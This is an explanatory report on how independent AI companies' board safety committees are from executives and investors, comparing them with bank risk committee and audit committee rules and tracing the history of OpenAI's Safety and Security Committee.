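# Independence of AI company board safety committees from executives and investors

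## What is a board safety committee, and from whom should it be independent?

A board safety committee is a group of a company's directors who oversee the safety and security of its AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, formed one in May 2024, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, now has one too. Such committees are still uncommon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded the safety policies of 12 developers, credited only three with risk oversight at board level: OpenAI, the South Korean internet company Naver, and Anthropic. Anthropic received a far lower mark than the other two because it had no designated risk committee at the time.

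More board safety committees may follow. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The six (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review their compliance, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). How much such a meeting achieves will depend on who sits on the committee and how "independent" is defined.

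### What a board does

A company's chief executive and other managers run it from day to day, under the authority of its board of directors. The State of Delaware's *Directors and Officers*, the statute on boards that applies to both OpenAI and Anthropic, requires a company's business to be managed "by or under the direction of a board of directors". In practice, the board mostly directs the managers rather than running the company itself. It approves strategy, hires the chief executive, monitors the results and replaces the chief executive if necessary.

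Some countries split management and supervision between two bodies, with no managers on the supervisory one. American companies have a single board, and the chief executive usually sits on it. The chief executive may therefore help supervise work that he or she also leads, which is why the independence of board committees becomes a concern.

Directors owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties of loyalty and care. Loyalty requires them to put the company's interests before their own. Care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and to read critically what managers give them. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* calls the "business judgment rule" the centrepiece of the state's company law. Under this rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision that directors took carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out badly, so long as most of them had no conflicting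 interest in it. A court is thus unlikely to correct a poor decision about releasing a model, so choosing the right directors matters a great deal.

### Committees that advise and committees that decide

A full board does not have time to study every subject closely, so it assigns some to committees of its members. Delaware law allows a board to give a committee nearly all of its own powers, except changing the company's bylaws and approving matters that require a shareholder vote. A board can also limit a committee to studying a question and reporting back. Under the corporate governance principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, publishes with the G20, committees normally monitor and advise, and the whole board remains responsible for the decision unless the law provides otherwise.

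AI companies give their board safety committees different powers. At OpenAI, the chief executive or his designee ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the company's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt the release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's committee has a weaker formal role. The prospectus for the company's stock market listing describes a committee that helps to oversee safety. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final judgement on risk assessments and release plans. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) notes one exception: the board and the company's outside trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies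 heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already poses much of the risk.

Membership matters most when a committee can make decisions itself. The full board can reject slanted advice from an advisory committee, but it has no such check on a committee with the power to halt a release. That decision may also take very few votes. Under Delaware's default rules, a majority of the members must be present, and a majority of those present decides. Three members of a four-person committee can therefore hold a valid meeting and two of them can decide the vote, so a chief executive on the committee would need the support of only one other member.

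An advisory committee can still do harm, because its members may be the only directors who have read the test results closely, and Delaware law protects other directors who rely on its report in good faith.

### Whose influence is at issue

Four groups might sit on a board safety committee or influence it from outside. The most obvious is management, meaning the chief executive and the people who report to them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sat on the company's first safety committee.

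Strategic investors are shareholders that are also suppliers, customers, partners or competitors of the company, as Microsoft is to OpenAI. They may want to choose a director. That director is not supposed to act as the investor's delegate, and the OECD warns against treating a board as an assembly of representatives.

Board observers attend meetings and receive the board's papers but cannot vote. Because they are not directors, they do not owe a director's fiduciary duty. Investors often negotiate for an observer, but not all observers represent investors. For example, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is a director of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and an observer on the board of OpenAI's for-profit company.

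The last group is directors who hold no management job but own shares in the company or do business with it.

### Four meanings of independence

People who call a director independent may mean any of these things:

1. The director has no job in management.
2. The director has no financial interest in the outcome.
3. The director does not depend, personally or in business, on the people he or she oversees.
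4. Someone other than those people appointed the director.

Directors are often independent of executives or of investors, but not both. A venture capitalist with a large stake in the company has no job in management but stands to gain or lose a lot of money. A retired professor may own no shares but depend on the chief executive for getting and keeping the seat. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint a majority of the company's directors, is another mixed case. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the founders helped select the first of them. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role could either preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

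The law does not weigh the four equally. Delaware's definition of a "disinterested director", written for deals in which an insider has a stake, depends on financial interests and on relationships, including family and employment, that would reasonably be expected to impair the director's judgement. Appointment counts for much less, because the statute says that nomination by an interested person is not in itself evidence against a director. The OECD puts independence from management first, adds independence from large shareholders where they are powerful, and sees no general bar to shareholders serving as directors. Bank regulators and stock exchanges apply these ideas through tests with numerical limits.

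These tests all check for the absence of ties. A person can pass every one and still have poor judgement or none of the knowledge the job requires, so the OECD suggests that rules also describe the qualities a good independent director should have.

### A 90-day delay

Sharma asks readers to imagine a launch that is delayed after the company has promised delivery to customers and reserved computing capacity. He suggests that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve any launch.

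Say the company is worth $40 billion and is three weeks from releasing a new model. Its safety team finds signs that the model could help attackers break into power grids, and asks for 90 more days of testing. Waiting would cost shareholders $1 billion: $400 million for reserved computing that would sit idle, $350 million in lost sales, and $250 million because investors in a funding round due to close after the launch would pay less for their shares.

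The chief executive made the promises to customers and is negotiating the funding round. A delay damages both, along with the chief executive's bonus and reputation for delivery, and nobody will see the accident it prevents. But an accident could end the chief executive's career, and he or she knows more than almost anyone about whether 90 days of testing would find the fault.

Suppose a cloud computing company owns 10% of the shares, rents computing to the AI company and resells the model to its own customers. A three-month delay would cost it $100 million as its share of the loss, plus resale income, though it would collect the rent either way. But if it is also building a rival model, it might benefit from the delay. Its interests could push it towards either answer, for reasons that have little to do with power grids.

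If the cloud company has an observer in the room, that person can argue about the delay but cannot vote on it. The observer will also learn about the flaw before the other investors do, while the cloud company is deciding whether to put more money into the round. The safety team may speak less freely as a result.

A director who owns 0.5% of the shares, worth $200 million, would lose $5 million from the delay. Another director owns no shares but runs a software firm whose next product depends on the new model, and losing a quarter could hurt that firm more than losing $5 million would hurt a rich shareholder. A director with neither shares nor business ties loses no money whichever way the vote goes, but may lose the seat for voting to delay if the chief executive controls next year's nominations.

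### Why loyalty to shareholders is not enough

Companies have long used independent directors to oversee their accounts, but this is an imperfect model for a safety committee. When managers inflate profits, the main victims are investors. A director who is loyal to shareholders therefore wants honest accounts, and keeping managers off the audit committee removes much of the conflict of interest.

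Much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people who own no part of the company. Suppose that launching a model now carries a 2% chance of an accident that does $200 billion of damage, and that 90 days of testing would remove the danger but cost the company $1 billion. Shareholders can lose no more than the $40 billion their shares are worth, so their expected loss from launching is 2% of $40 billion, or $0.8 billion, which is less than the cost of waiting. The expected damage overall is 2% of $200 billion, or $4 billion, which is four times the cost of waiting. A director who considered only the shareholders' interests would therefore vote to launch, even with no job in management, no shares and no ties to anyone.

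The general point comes from work on banks after the 2008 financial crisis. *Corporate Governance and Systemic Externalities* (Armour and Gordon, 2012) set out the conditions under which maximising a company's share price also serves society. One is that law and regulation make the company bear the social costs of what it does. A later article, *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value*, found that the largest banks did not meet this condition, because their failure does far more damage than lawsuits could make them pay for. It added that the damage also hurts most of the banks' own shareholders, because they hold many other investments. By the same logic, a pension fund with a small stake in the invented company might well prefer the delay, while a founder whose whole fortune is in its shares would not.

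For AI, the gap between the harm a company causes and what it pays could be even wider, because no court could make a company pay after a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that he sees a meaningful risk of such a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" over AI in the very near term.

Company law offers a partial answer in the public benefit corporation (PBC), the legal form of both Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company. A PBC's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. In July 2026 a Delaware court ruled for the first time on what this means for directors' duties, in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026). The company needed capital, and a committee of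 independent directors agreed to a financing that could raise two existing investors' holdings from about 25% to nearly 85%. Some shareholders sued. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed their claims, holding that PBC directors selling control of a company, unlike directors of an ordinary company, do not have to seek only the best price for shareholders. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) stresses that the ruling gives informed and disinterested directors considerable protection.

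PBC directors could therefore vote for the 90-day delay without betraying their shareholders, or just as safely vote against it, because they decide how much weight to give the power grid. Under the State of Delaware's *Public Benefit Corporations* statute, directors owe no duty to outsiders on account of the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the interests involved, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The statute protects any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could approve, and owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing those interests.

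Some scholars worry that this discretion could hurt investors. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) object that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from profit-seeking investors and then let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to give up.

### Ignorant or weak outsiders

A committee made up wholly of outsiders may also do its job badly. Part-time directors know less about the company than its managers do, and the managers write most of what the directors read. A safety team's results are hard to judge without technical training, and a committee that cannot judge them will tend either to approve whatever the chief executive proposes or to object to the wrong things. Recruiting experts helps, and Christiano gave supplying expertise as one of his aims in joining OpenAI's committee. But even an expert committee may lack the support to enforce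 its decisions. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and four days later he returned, while most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review blamed a breakdown in trust and not a dispute over safety, so the episode does not directly test a safety committee. But a committee that halted a lucrative launch could face opposition from the same employees and investors.

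## Whom do bank and stock exchange rules keep off such committees?

Financial regulators have long had to weigh outsiders' independence against insiders' knowledge when setting rules for two other kinds of board committee. A bank's risk committee oversees the risks the bank takes with other people's money, and a listed company's audit committee oversees its accounts and outside auditor. American bank regulation allows a chief executive to sit on the risk committee, but EU law does not. The American rule on audit committees excludes anyone who takes even a small consulting fee from the company.

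### American bank regulators

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises the holding companies that own most American banks. Its Regulation YY requires holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets to have a risk committee, which approves the company's risk policies and oversees how they work in practice. A similar rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) covers holding companies with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets.

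eCFR's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies With Total Consolidated Assets* (2014) requires only the committee's chair to be independent, and only one member to have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. The regulation also calls for "an independent committee of the board of directors", but "independent" here means that the committee has no other function and reports directly to the full board.

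The chair has to pass three tests:

1. He or she has not been an officer or employee of the company in the past three years.
2. No member of his or her immediate family has been an executive officer of the company in that time.
3. He or she counts as independent under stock exchange rules. If the company is unlisted, it must satisfy the Federal Reserve that the chair would qualify.

The regulation doesn't stop the chief executive from taking one of the other seats. Read literally, it would even allow every member except the independent chair to be a manager, as long as someone on the committee had the right experience. The Federal Reserve relies more on getting information to the committee. Each company must have a chief risk officer who reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive, and whose pay must be consistent with giving an objective view of the risks. The Federal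 Reserve last amended these requirements in 2019, and they were still in force in July 2026.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks rather than their holding companies, sets no membership test for the risk committee. Its "heightened standards" call for at least two independent directors on the whole board, using nearly the same three tests. The OCC is stricter about what directors are told. A bank's risk managers should tell the board or its risk committee when they disagree significantly with the chief executive about a risk, and when the chief executive is not following the bank's risk rules. The board or the committee also approves the hiring, dismissal and pay of the bank's top risk manager. An AI company could adopt equivalent rules for its head of safety, whoever sat on its committee.

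The OCC (2025) has proposed raising the threshold for these standards from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion. That would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to 8, according to KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026). The bulletins the OCC (2026) had issued by 13 November included no final rule. The agency amended the standards in April 2026 but kept the requirement for two independent directors.

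### The Basel Committee and the European Union

The Basel Committee, a body of central banks and bank supervisors from the main financial centres, recommends more independence than either American regulator requires. It still lists its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) as current. In *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices* (2026), it invited comments until 26 June 2026 on a consolidated collection that includes its governance guidance.

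*Corporate governance* (2026), a chapter of that collection, says a risk committee should have a majority of independent members and an independent chair who does not chair the board or any other committee. That would allow a chief executive to sit in the minority. But where a country allows executives on boards, the chapter suggests keeping them off committees altogether as one way to secure objectivity.

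The Basel Committee defines an independent director as one who has no management job and is under no undue influence, "internal or external, political or ownership", that would impede objective judgement. An investor's employee might well fail this test. The definition sets no numerical limits, so somebody has to judge each case. Directors, including independent ones, should also abstain from voting on any matter where they may have a conflict of interest.

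None of this binds a bank directly. Member countries agree to apply the Basel Committee's standards in full and to have their compliance monitored. That monitoring does not cover guidelines, according to the *Basel Consolidated Guidelines*.

Article 76 of the European Union's Capital Requirements Directive requires every significant bank to have a risk committee made up of board members who perform no executive function in the bank. Each member must have appropriate knowledge, skills and expertise, whereas Regulation YY requires only one member to have experience. In Britain, the *Risk Committee* part of the bank regulator's PRA Rulebook also bars executives from the committee.

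The EU bar applies only to management jobs, so a large shareholder, a supplier or a major borrower could sit on the committee. Guidelines from the European Banking Authority (EBA) partly address this by calling for an independent chair and a majority of independent members at the most systemically important banks. The directive also does not define "significant". The EBA has advised that member states should apply their own criteria, so a medium-sized bank might need a risk committee in one country but not in another.

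### The audit committee rule

The United States tightened its rules on audit committees after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, and in 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted Rule 10A-3 under the act. The rule bars stock exchanges from listing a company unless every member of its audit committee is an independent director. The SEC last amended the rule in 2008, and the text in eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees* is current to June 2026.

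The rule disqualifies people who take certain fees from the company or are affiliated with it. Apart from pay for board service, a committee member may not accept any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company or its subsidiaries. There is no minimum, so even a $500 fee disqualifies a member. Fees to the member's spouse also count, as do fees to a law firm, consultancy, accounting firm or investment bank where the member is a partner or executive. A fixed pension for past work at the company does not count.

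According to FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence*, the SEC left the stock exchanges to set rules on other commercial relationships, including ordinary trade with the company. It also left them to decide how far back to look, because its own rule covers only current ties.

A committee member may not be affiliated with the company, which means the member may not control it, be controlled by it, or share a controller with it. Control is the power to direct the company's management and policies through shares, a contract or some other means. A person who is not an executive officer and owns no more than 10% of any class of voting shares is treated as not having control. Above 10% there is no presumption either way, and whether the person has control depends on the facts.

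If an investing company controls the AI company, the rule automatically treats the investor's executives, and any of its directors who are also its employees, as affiliates. But one of the investor's outside directors could still join the AI company's audit committee if otherwise independent of both companies.

Newly listed companies get time to comply. Their audit committees need one independent member at first, an independent majority after 90 days, and only independent members after a year.

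Rule 10A-3 also gives audit committees resources that would help weak outside directors on a safety committee. An audit committee can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must pay for them. The committee must also set up a way for employees to raise concerns about the accounts confidentially and anonymously. A safety committee with equivalent powers could commission its own tests of a model instead of relying on what managers chose to show it.

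The SEC was more lenient about the committees that set executives' pay. Under Rule 10C-1, reproduced in Deloitte's *Requirements Under Section 10C*, stock exchanges must consider fees and affiliation when they define independence for these committees, but they do not have to bar directors automatically for either.

### The stock exchanges' tests

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq normally require most of a listed company's directors to meet their definitions of an independent director. The directors who set executives' pay and choose candidates for the board must meet them too. Audit committee members must also satisfy the SEC's rule, which Nasdaq includes in its own Rule 5605, according to the Securities Law Blog.

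For a director to count as independent, the NYSE requires the board to find that he or she has no material relationship with the company. Nasdaq requires the board to find no relationship that would interfere with the director's independent judgement. Whatever the board finds, neither exchange counts a director as independent if he or she has worked for the company in the past three years, or has received more than $120,000 from it in any 12 months of that period, not counting board fees and some other payments such as pensions.

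The NYSE and Nasdaq have different rules on business dealings. The NYSE disqualifies a director who works for another firm if payments in either direction between that firm and the company exceeded the greater of $1 million or 2% of the other firm's revenue in any of the last three financial years. Nasdaq disqualifies a director who is a partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer of the other firm if such payments exceeded the greater of $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue in the current financial year or any of the past three.

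The NYSE does not, however, treat even a large shareholding as disqualifying in itself, because its concern, as it explains in its commentary, is independence from management. Nasdaq takes the same view.

Both exchanges also make an exception for controlled companies, in which one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors or independent committees for pay and nominations, but it must still have an independent audit committee. The exception exists because a majority owner can watch the managers itself and could replace the board anyway. The exception matters for Anthropic, where a trust elects most of the directors.

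Neither exchange requires a listed company to have a safety committee or restricts who can sit on one. An AI company could therefore put its chief executive in charge of its safety committee without breaking the listing rules.

### Six candidates

Take an invented AI company with revenue of $10 billion a year, and suppose that six people want to join one of its committees:

- The chief executive.
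- An executive of a technology partner that owns 27% of the voting shares. The partner has revenue of $300 billion. It receives $4 billion a year from the AI company for computing, and pays the AI company $1 billion a year for the right to resell its models.
- A board observer sent by another investor.
- The head of a large customer, which has revenue of $10 billion, owns no shares and pays the AI company $300 million a year.
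- A director who owns 2% of the shares and has no other tie.
- A professor with no ties at all.

In the table, everyone except the observer is already a director, and the company counts as a large bank under the three banking rules and as a listed company under the others. The SEC column covers only the audit committee. The exchange columns show the results of the numerical tests, but a board could still find that a candidate who passes them is not independent.

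| Candidate | Regulation YY | Basel guidelines | EU directive | SEC Rule 10A-3 | NYSE | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Can join, cannot chair | Discouraged | Barred | Barred | Not independent | Not independent |
| Executive of 27% partner | Can join; can chair only if independent under exchange rules | Can join, but probably not independent | Can join | Barred if the partner controls the company | Passes | Not independent |
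| Observer | Not a director | Not a director | Not a director | Not a director | Not a director | Not a director |
| Head of large customer | Can join; can chair only if independent under exchange rules | Can join; independence is a matter of judgement | Can join | Can join | Not independent | Passes |
| Director with 2% stake | Can join or chair | Probably independent | Can join | Can join | Passes | Passes |
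| Professor | Can join or chair | Independent | Can join if expert enough | Can join | Passes | Passes |

The two exchanges' rules give different results for both the partner and the customer. The NYSE compares the payments with the revenue of the candidate's own firm. Two percent of the partner's revenue is $6 billion, which is more than all the money passing between the two companies, so the rule doesn't exclude the partner's candidate. It does exclude the customer's candidate, because the customer pays $300 million and 2% of its revenue is only $200 million.

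Nasdaq limits each payment to 5% of the recipient's revenue, which is $500 million for the AI company. The partner's executive fails the independence test because the partner pays the AI company $1 billion, while the customer's head passes because the customer pays it $300 million.

The $4 billion computing bill falls within both exchanges' limits, although it equals 40% of the AI company's revenue, because it is less than 2% of the partner's revenue. The limits therefore detect this kind of dependence poorly, which is a serious gap in AI, where young companies depend on a few giant suppliers of computing. A careful board might still decide that the relationship was material.

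It is unclear whether the SEC rule would bar the partner's executive. A 27% stake is well above the safe limit of 10%, but it does not prove control. The partner would probably have little power over management if one other shareholder held 60% of the votes, but the case for calling the partner a controller would be much stronger if the other shares were widely scattered and it could also cut off the company's computing.

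The six tests do not cover the observer because they apply to directors. The SEC's Rule 10A-3 mentions observers once. It lets a foreign company listed in the United States have a representative of an affiliated shareholder attend its audit committee as an observer, despite that tie to a big shareholder, so long as the person does not vote, chair the committee or serve as an executive officer.

The last two candidates show how much the tests depend on the type of tie. If the AI company is worth $100 billion, the director with a 2% stake owns $2 billion of its shares and passes every numerical test. Accepting a $5,000 consulting fee would bar the professor from the audit committee, though the fee is far below either exchange's limit.

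### Why the rules disagree

The purpose of each committee helps explain these differences. An audit committee mainly protects shareholders. Managers can use consulting fees to win a director's loyalty, so the SEC bans such fees outright, but the exchanges have little reason to object to directors owning shares. The SEC has a narrower concern about controlling shareholders, who may have as much influence over the accounts as managers do and may use it against smaller shareholders.

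A bank's risk committee also has to protect depositors, whose interests the Basel Committee puts ahead of those of shareholders, particularly at retail banks. A definition of independence that covers pressure from owners suits this purpose better than one that covers only ties to managers.

Regulation YY fits its purpose less well. The Federal Reserve wants to protect the financial system, yet it uses the stock exchanges' definition of independence to decide who can chair the risk committee. That definition was developed to protect shareholders from managers. A chair with a very large stake in the bank could meet it and still want the bank to take more risk than is good for anyone else. AI companies that used the definition for their safety committees would have the same problem.

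The treatment of executives reflects a disagreement about expertise. Bank risks are technical and change quickly, and executives usually understand them best. American rules allow executives to be voting members of the committee and rely on an independent chair to keep control of the discussion. EU rules exclude executives from membership and require every member to know enough to do without them. But a committee can question executives without giving them votes, so needing their knowledge does not by itself justify giving them seats.

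### How far the comparison reaches

The risk committee is a closer model for AI than the audit committee, because it deals with future harm, much of which would fall on outsiders. But a bank's risk committee mostly approves policies and watches how managers apply them, while OpenAI's committee can halt a particular launch. Under Regulation YY, a bank's senior managers must weigh the risks of each new product that could significantly affect its ability to meet its cash needs, and then approve the product themselves. The case for excluding the chief executive is stronger at OpenAI than at a bank, because he would be voting on whether to overrule his own decision rather than helping to write rules for the whole business.

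Banks also have outside supervisors such as the OCC, which can take enforcement action against a bank that falls short of its standards. A stock exchange can delist a company that breaks its audit committee rule. If a bank's risk committee is weak, other safeguards therefore remain. An AI company's safety committee has fewer safeguards behind it, so errors in choosing its members could do more harm.

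A strict ban on fees, with a three-year look-back, could leave a safety committee with very few qualified candidates. A bank can choose among many retired bankers and accountants who have no tie to it. Far fewer people can judge whether a new model might help someone attack a power grid, and many of those have recently worked for an AI company, advised one or taken its research money. A company could still exclude its own executives and its largest commercial partners, since those groups are small.

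The main laws and codes on advanced AI do not determine who may sit on a board safety committee. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework that includes a description of their internal governance practices. It does not require a board safety committee or restrict its membership. The closest it comes to an independence rule is a provision on whistleblowing. Large developers must share employees' anonymous reports of danger with officers and directors every quarter, but not with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

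The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer. It is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to assign clear responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks. They can give this job to a committee of the board "in its supervisory function", a phrase familiar from European bank law, or to another suitable independent body. But the code does not adopt the banks' membership test or limit shareholdings or business ties.

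No known law or code contains a membership test written specifically for AI safety committees. The six companies that signed the White House accord will need a definition of independence before their committees meet in January 2027. The stock exchanges' definition is the easiest to borrow because the companies' lawyers already know it, but it allows a very large shareholder to count as independent.

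## Should the chief executive sit on the committee?

American bank rules allow a chief executive to sit on the risk committee, but EU rules do not. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was a founding member of the company's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. He left less than four months later, just as the committee gained a say over when models are released.

### OpenAI's first committee

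The board formed the SSC during a public row over safety. Earlier that month, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike had resigned. They had led the company's "Superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products", according to *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024).

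OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, also chaired the committee. The other directors on it were Altman; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI also put five of its employees on the committee: the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Counting Altman, six of the nine members worked for the company. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June after becoming a director.

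OpenAI did not say whether the five employees on the committee could vote, but votes mattered less than usual because the committee could only advise the full board. The committee's first task was to evaluate and improve the company's safeguards over 90 days. Altman and the five employees ran those safeguards, so they were reviewing their own work.

### Who objected

The most direct criticism was that the committee had too many insiders. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* repeated a complaint from the news site TechCrunch about the outside experts OpenAI had promised to consult. The company had named only two, the former cybersecurity official Rob Joyce and the former Justice Department official John Carlin, and had not disclosed how many others there would be or how much influence they would have. Morris expected Altman's role to attract scrutiny because of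 Leike's allegations.

Other critics distrusted OpenAI's leaders more generally. Two days before the announcement, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and then lost their board seats, argued in *The Economist* that AI companies could not be relied on to govern themselves under pressure to make a profit. Tech.co's *Sam Altman Leaves OpenAI’s Safety Committee but Accountability Still Questioned* (2024) reported that senators and former employees had criticised Altman's place on the committee, but the statements it quoted were broader. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, complained that OpenAI was marginalising people who worked mainly on safety. Senator Angus King and four colleagues urged the company to keep its public promises.

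The complaint about Altman's own record would not rule out giving the seat to a more trusted chief executive. The complaint that managers were judging their own work applies to any chief executive, so only that complaint supports a general rule against chief executives sitting on the committee.

### The change in September 2024

OpenAI published the results of the 90-day review on 16 September. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists independent governance of safety as the committee's first recommendation, so a committee that included Altman had proposed its own replacement. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed, but the new list did not include Altman, Taylor or the five employees.

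Taylor was not an executive, but replacing him brought OpenAI into line with the Basel Committee's advice that the head of a risk committee should not also chair the board.

The committee also gained the power, together with the full board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI promised it regular contact with the safety and security teams. But "company leadership" would brief the committee on the safety tests for major models, so it still depended on managers for much of what it knew.

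In *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, Morris (2024) inferred that OpenAI removed him to address concerns about conflicts of interest. That is plausible, but OpenAI has not confirmed it, and a spokesperson declined to comment when a reporter asked about Altman's departure (*Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*).

### The case for a seat

A chief executive knows things that part-time directors cannot easily find out, such as how far to trust a particular test or which safeguards engineers could finish within a month. Warnings also tend to start inside the company, so a committee of outsiders would normally hear of them second-hand. In September 2026 OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because its own researchers had raised security concerns, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Saachi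 Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Decisions may also be quicker with the chief executive in the room. Suppose a committee will accept a launch only if the company restricts the model's hacking abilities to vetted customers. A chief executive who is there can tell the members whether that is feasible and set engineers to work the same afternoon. Otherwise, the proposal may go back and forth for a week, and a rival may launch first.

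The chief executive also has to carry out the committee's decisions. At OpenAI, he is responsible for providing enough staff and money to implement the safety rules. A chief executive who helped shape a decision may carry it out with more conviction, and will find it harder to tell employees that ignorant outsiders imposed it. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors found that they could achieve little without employees' support.

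The first two arguments are good reasons for the chief executive to attend the meeting, but they do not require giving him or her a vote. The third offers some support for a vote, but a chief executive must carry out the board's lawful decisions whether or not he or she voted for them, and one who would do so half-heartedly after losing an argument is a problem for the whole board.

### The case against

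A chief executive on OpenAI's committee would be hearing an appeal against his own decision to release a model.

The chief executive's vote would also make a difference only when the other members want to halt a launch and the chief executive does not. A chief executive who wants to stop a launch can do so without a committee seat. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

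Including the chief executive can make a large difference on a small committee. Under Delaware's default rules, two members of a committee of three outside directors can order a halt. If the chief executive joins as a fourth member and votes against the halt, two votes are no longer a majority, so all three outside directors have to agree.

A chief executive can also influence a meeting without voting, by helping to decide what goes on the agenda, how much time each item gets and whether members see test results two weeks before a launch or the night before. Some of that influence comes with the job, and a good committee chair can limit it by setting the agenda and deadlines. That is harder if the chief executive is a member with an equal right to shape the meeting.

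The chief executive's presence may also discourage other people at the meeting, including directors, from speaking openly. The head of safety systems may be reluctant to voice doubts about a model that the chief executive has promised to customers, especially if the chief executive sets his or her pay. Of the four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, only D'Angelo kept his seat, and six months later he was on a safety committee with Altman. Nobody has shown that this affected the committee's work, but its members had good reason to know that opposing the chief executive could lead to losing a board seat.

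### Why a stricter committee may hear less

Removing the chief executive could backfire if he or she responds by telling the committee less. Two finance economists, Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, modelled this problem in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). A "friendly" board in their sense is one that is less independent of the chief executive. The model runs roughly as follows:

1. Shareholders choose how independent the board will be.
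2. The chief executive knows things about the company that the directors do not, and decides whether to share them.
3. The directors have two jobs, advising the chief executive and monitoring him or her. Information makes them better at both.
4. Either the chief executive or the board ends up choosing the company's project. The chief executive prefers a somewhat different project from the one that is best for shareholders, and also values being in control. The more closely the board monitors, the likelier it is to take over the choice.

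A chief executive who shares information with the board gets better advice but also makes the board more likely to interfere. Sharing is riskier for the chief executive when the board is independent, because an independent board monitors harder. If the board is strict enough, the chief executive withholds information, and shareholders lose both the advice and much of the monitoring. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders are sometimes better off with a friendlier board.

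Some invented figures show how this could apply to a safety committee. Suppose a chief executive has seen a worrying test result just before a launch. The committee's advice about it is worth $10 million to the chief executive, and avoiding a halt is worth $25 million. A friendly committee would halt the launch 25% of the time if it knew about the result, and 5% of the time if it did not. Telling the committee raises the chance of a halt by 20 percentage points, so the expected cost to the chief executive is 20% of $25 million, or $5 million. The advice is worth more, so the chief executive tells the committee.

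A strict committee would halt the launch 60% of the time if it knew about the result, and 10% of the time if it did not. Telling the committee therefore raises the chance of a halt by 50 percentage points, which costs the chief executive an expected $12.5 million (50% of $25 million). That is more than the committee's advice is worth to the chief executive, so the committee never hears about the result.

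In general, the chief executive speaks up if

The chief executive gains by informing the committee if its advice is worth more than the expected loss from a higher chance of a halt. That expected loss is the amount by which informing the committee raises the chance of a halt, multiplied by what the chief executive would lose if one happened.

The table adds two ways of changing the outcome for the strict committee.

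| Committee | Chance of a halt if told | Chance of a halt if not told | Does the chief executive tell it? | Actual chance of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 25% | 5% | Yes | 25% |
| Strict | 60% | 10% | No | 10% |
| Strict, and safety staff report to it directly | 60% | 10% | No, but it finds out anyway | 60% |
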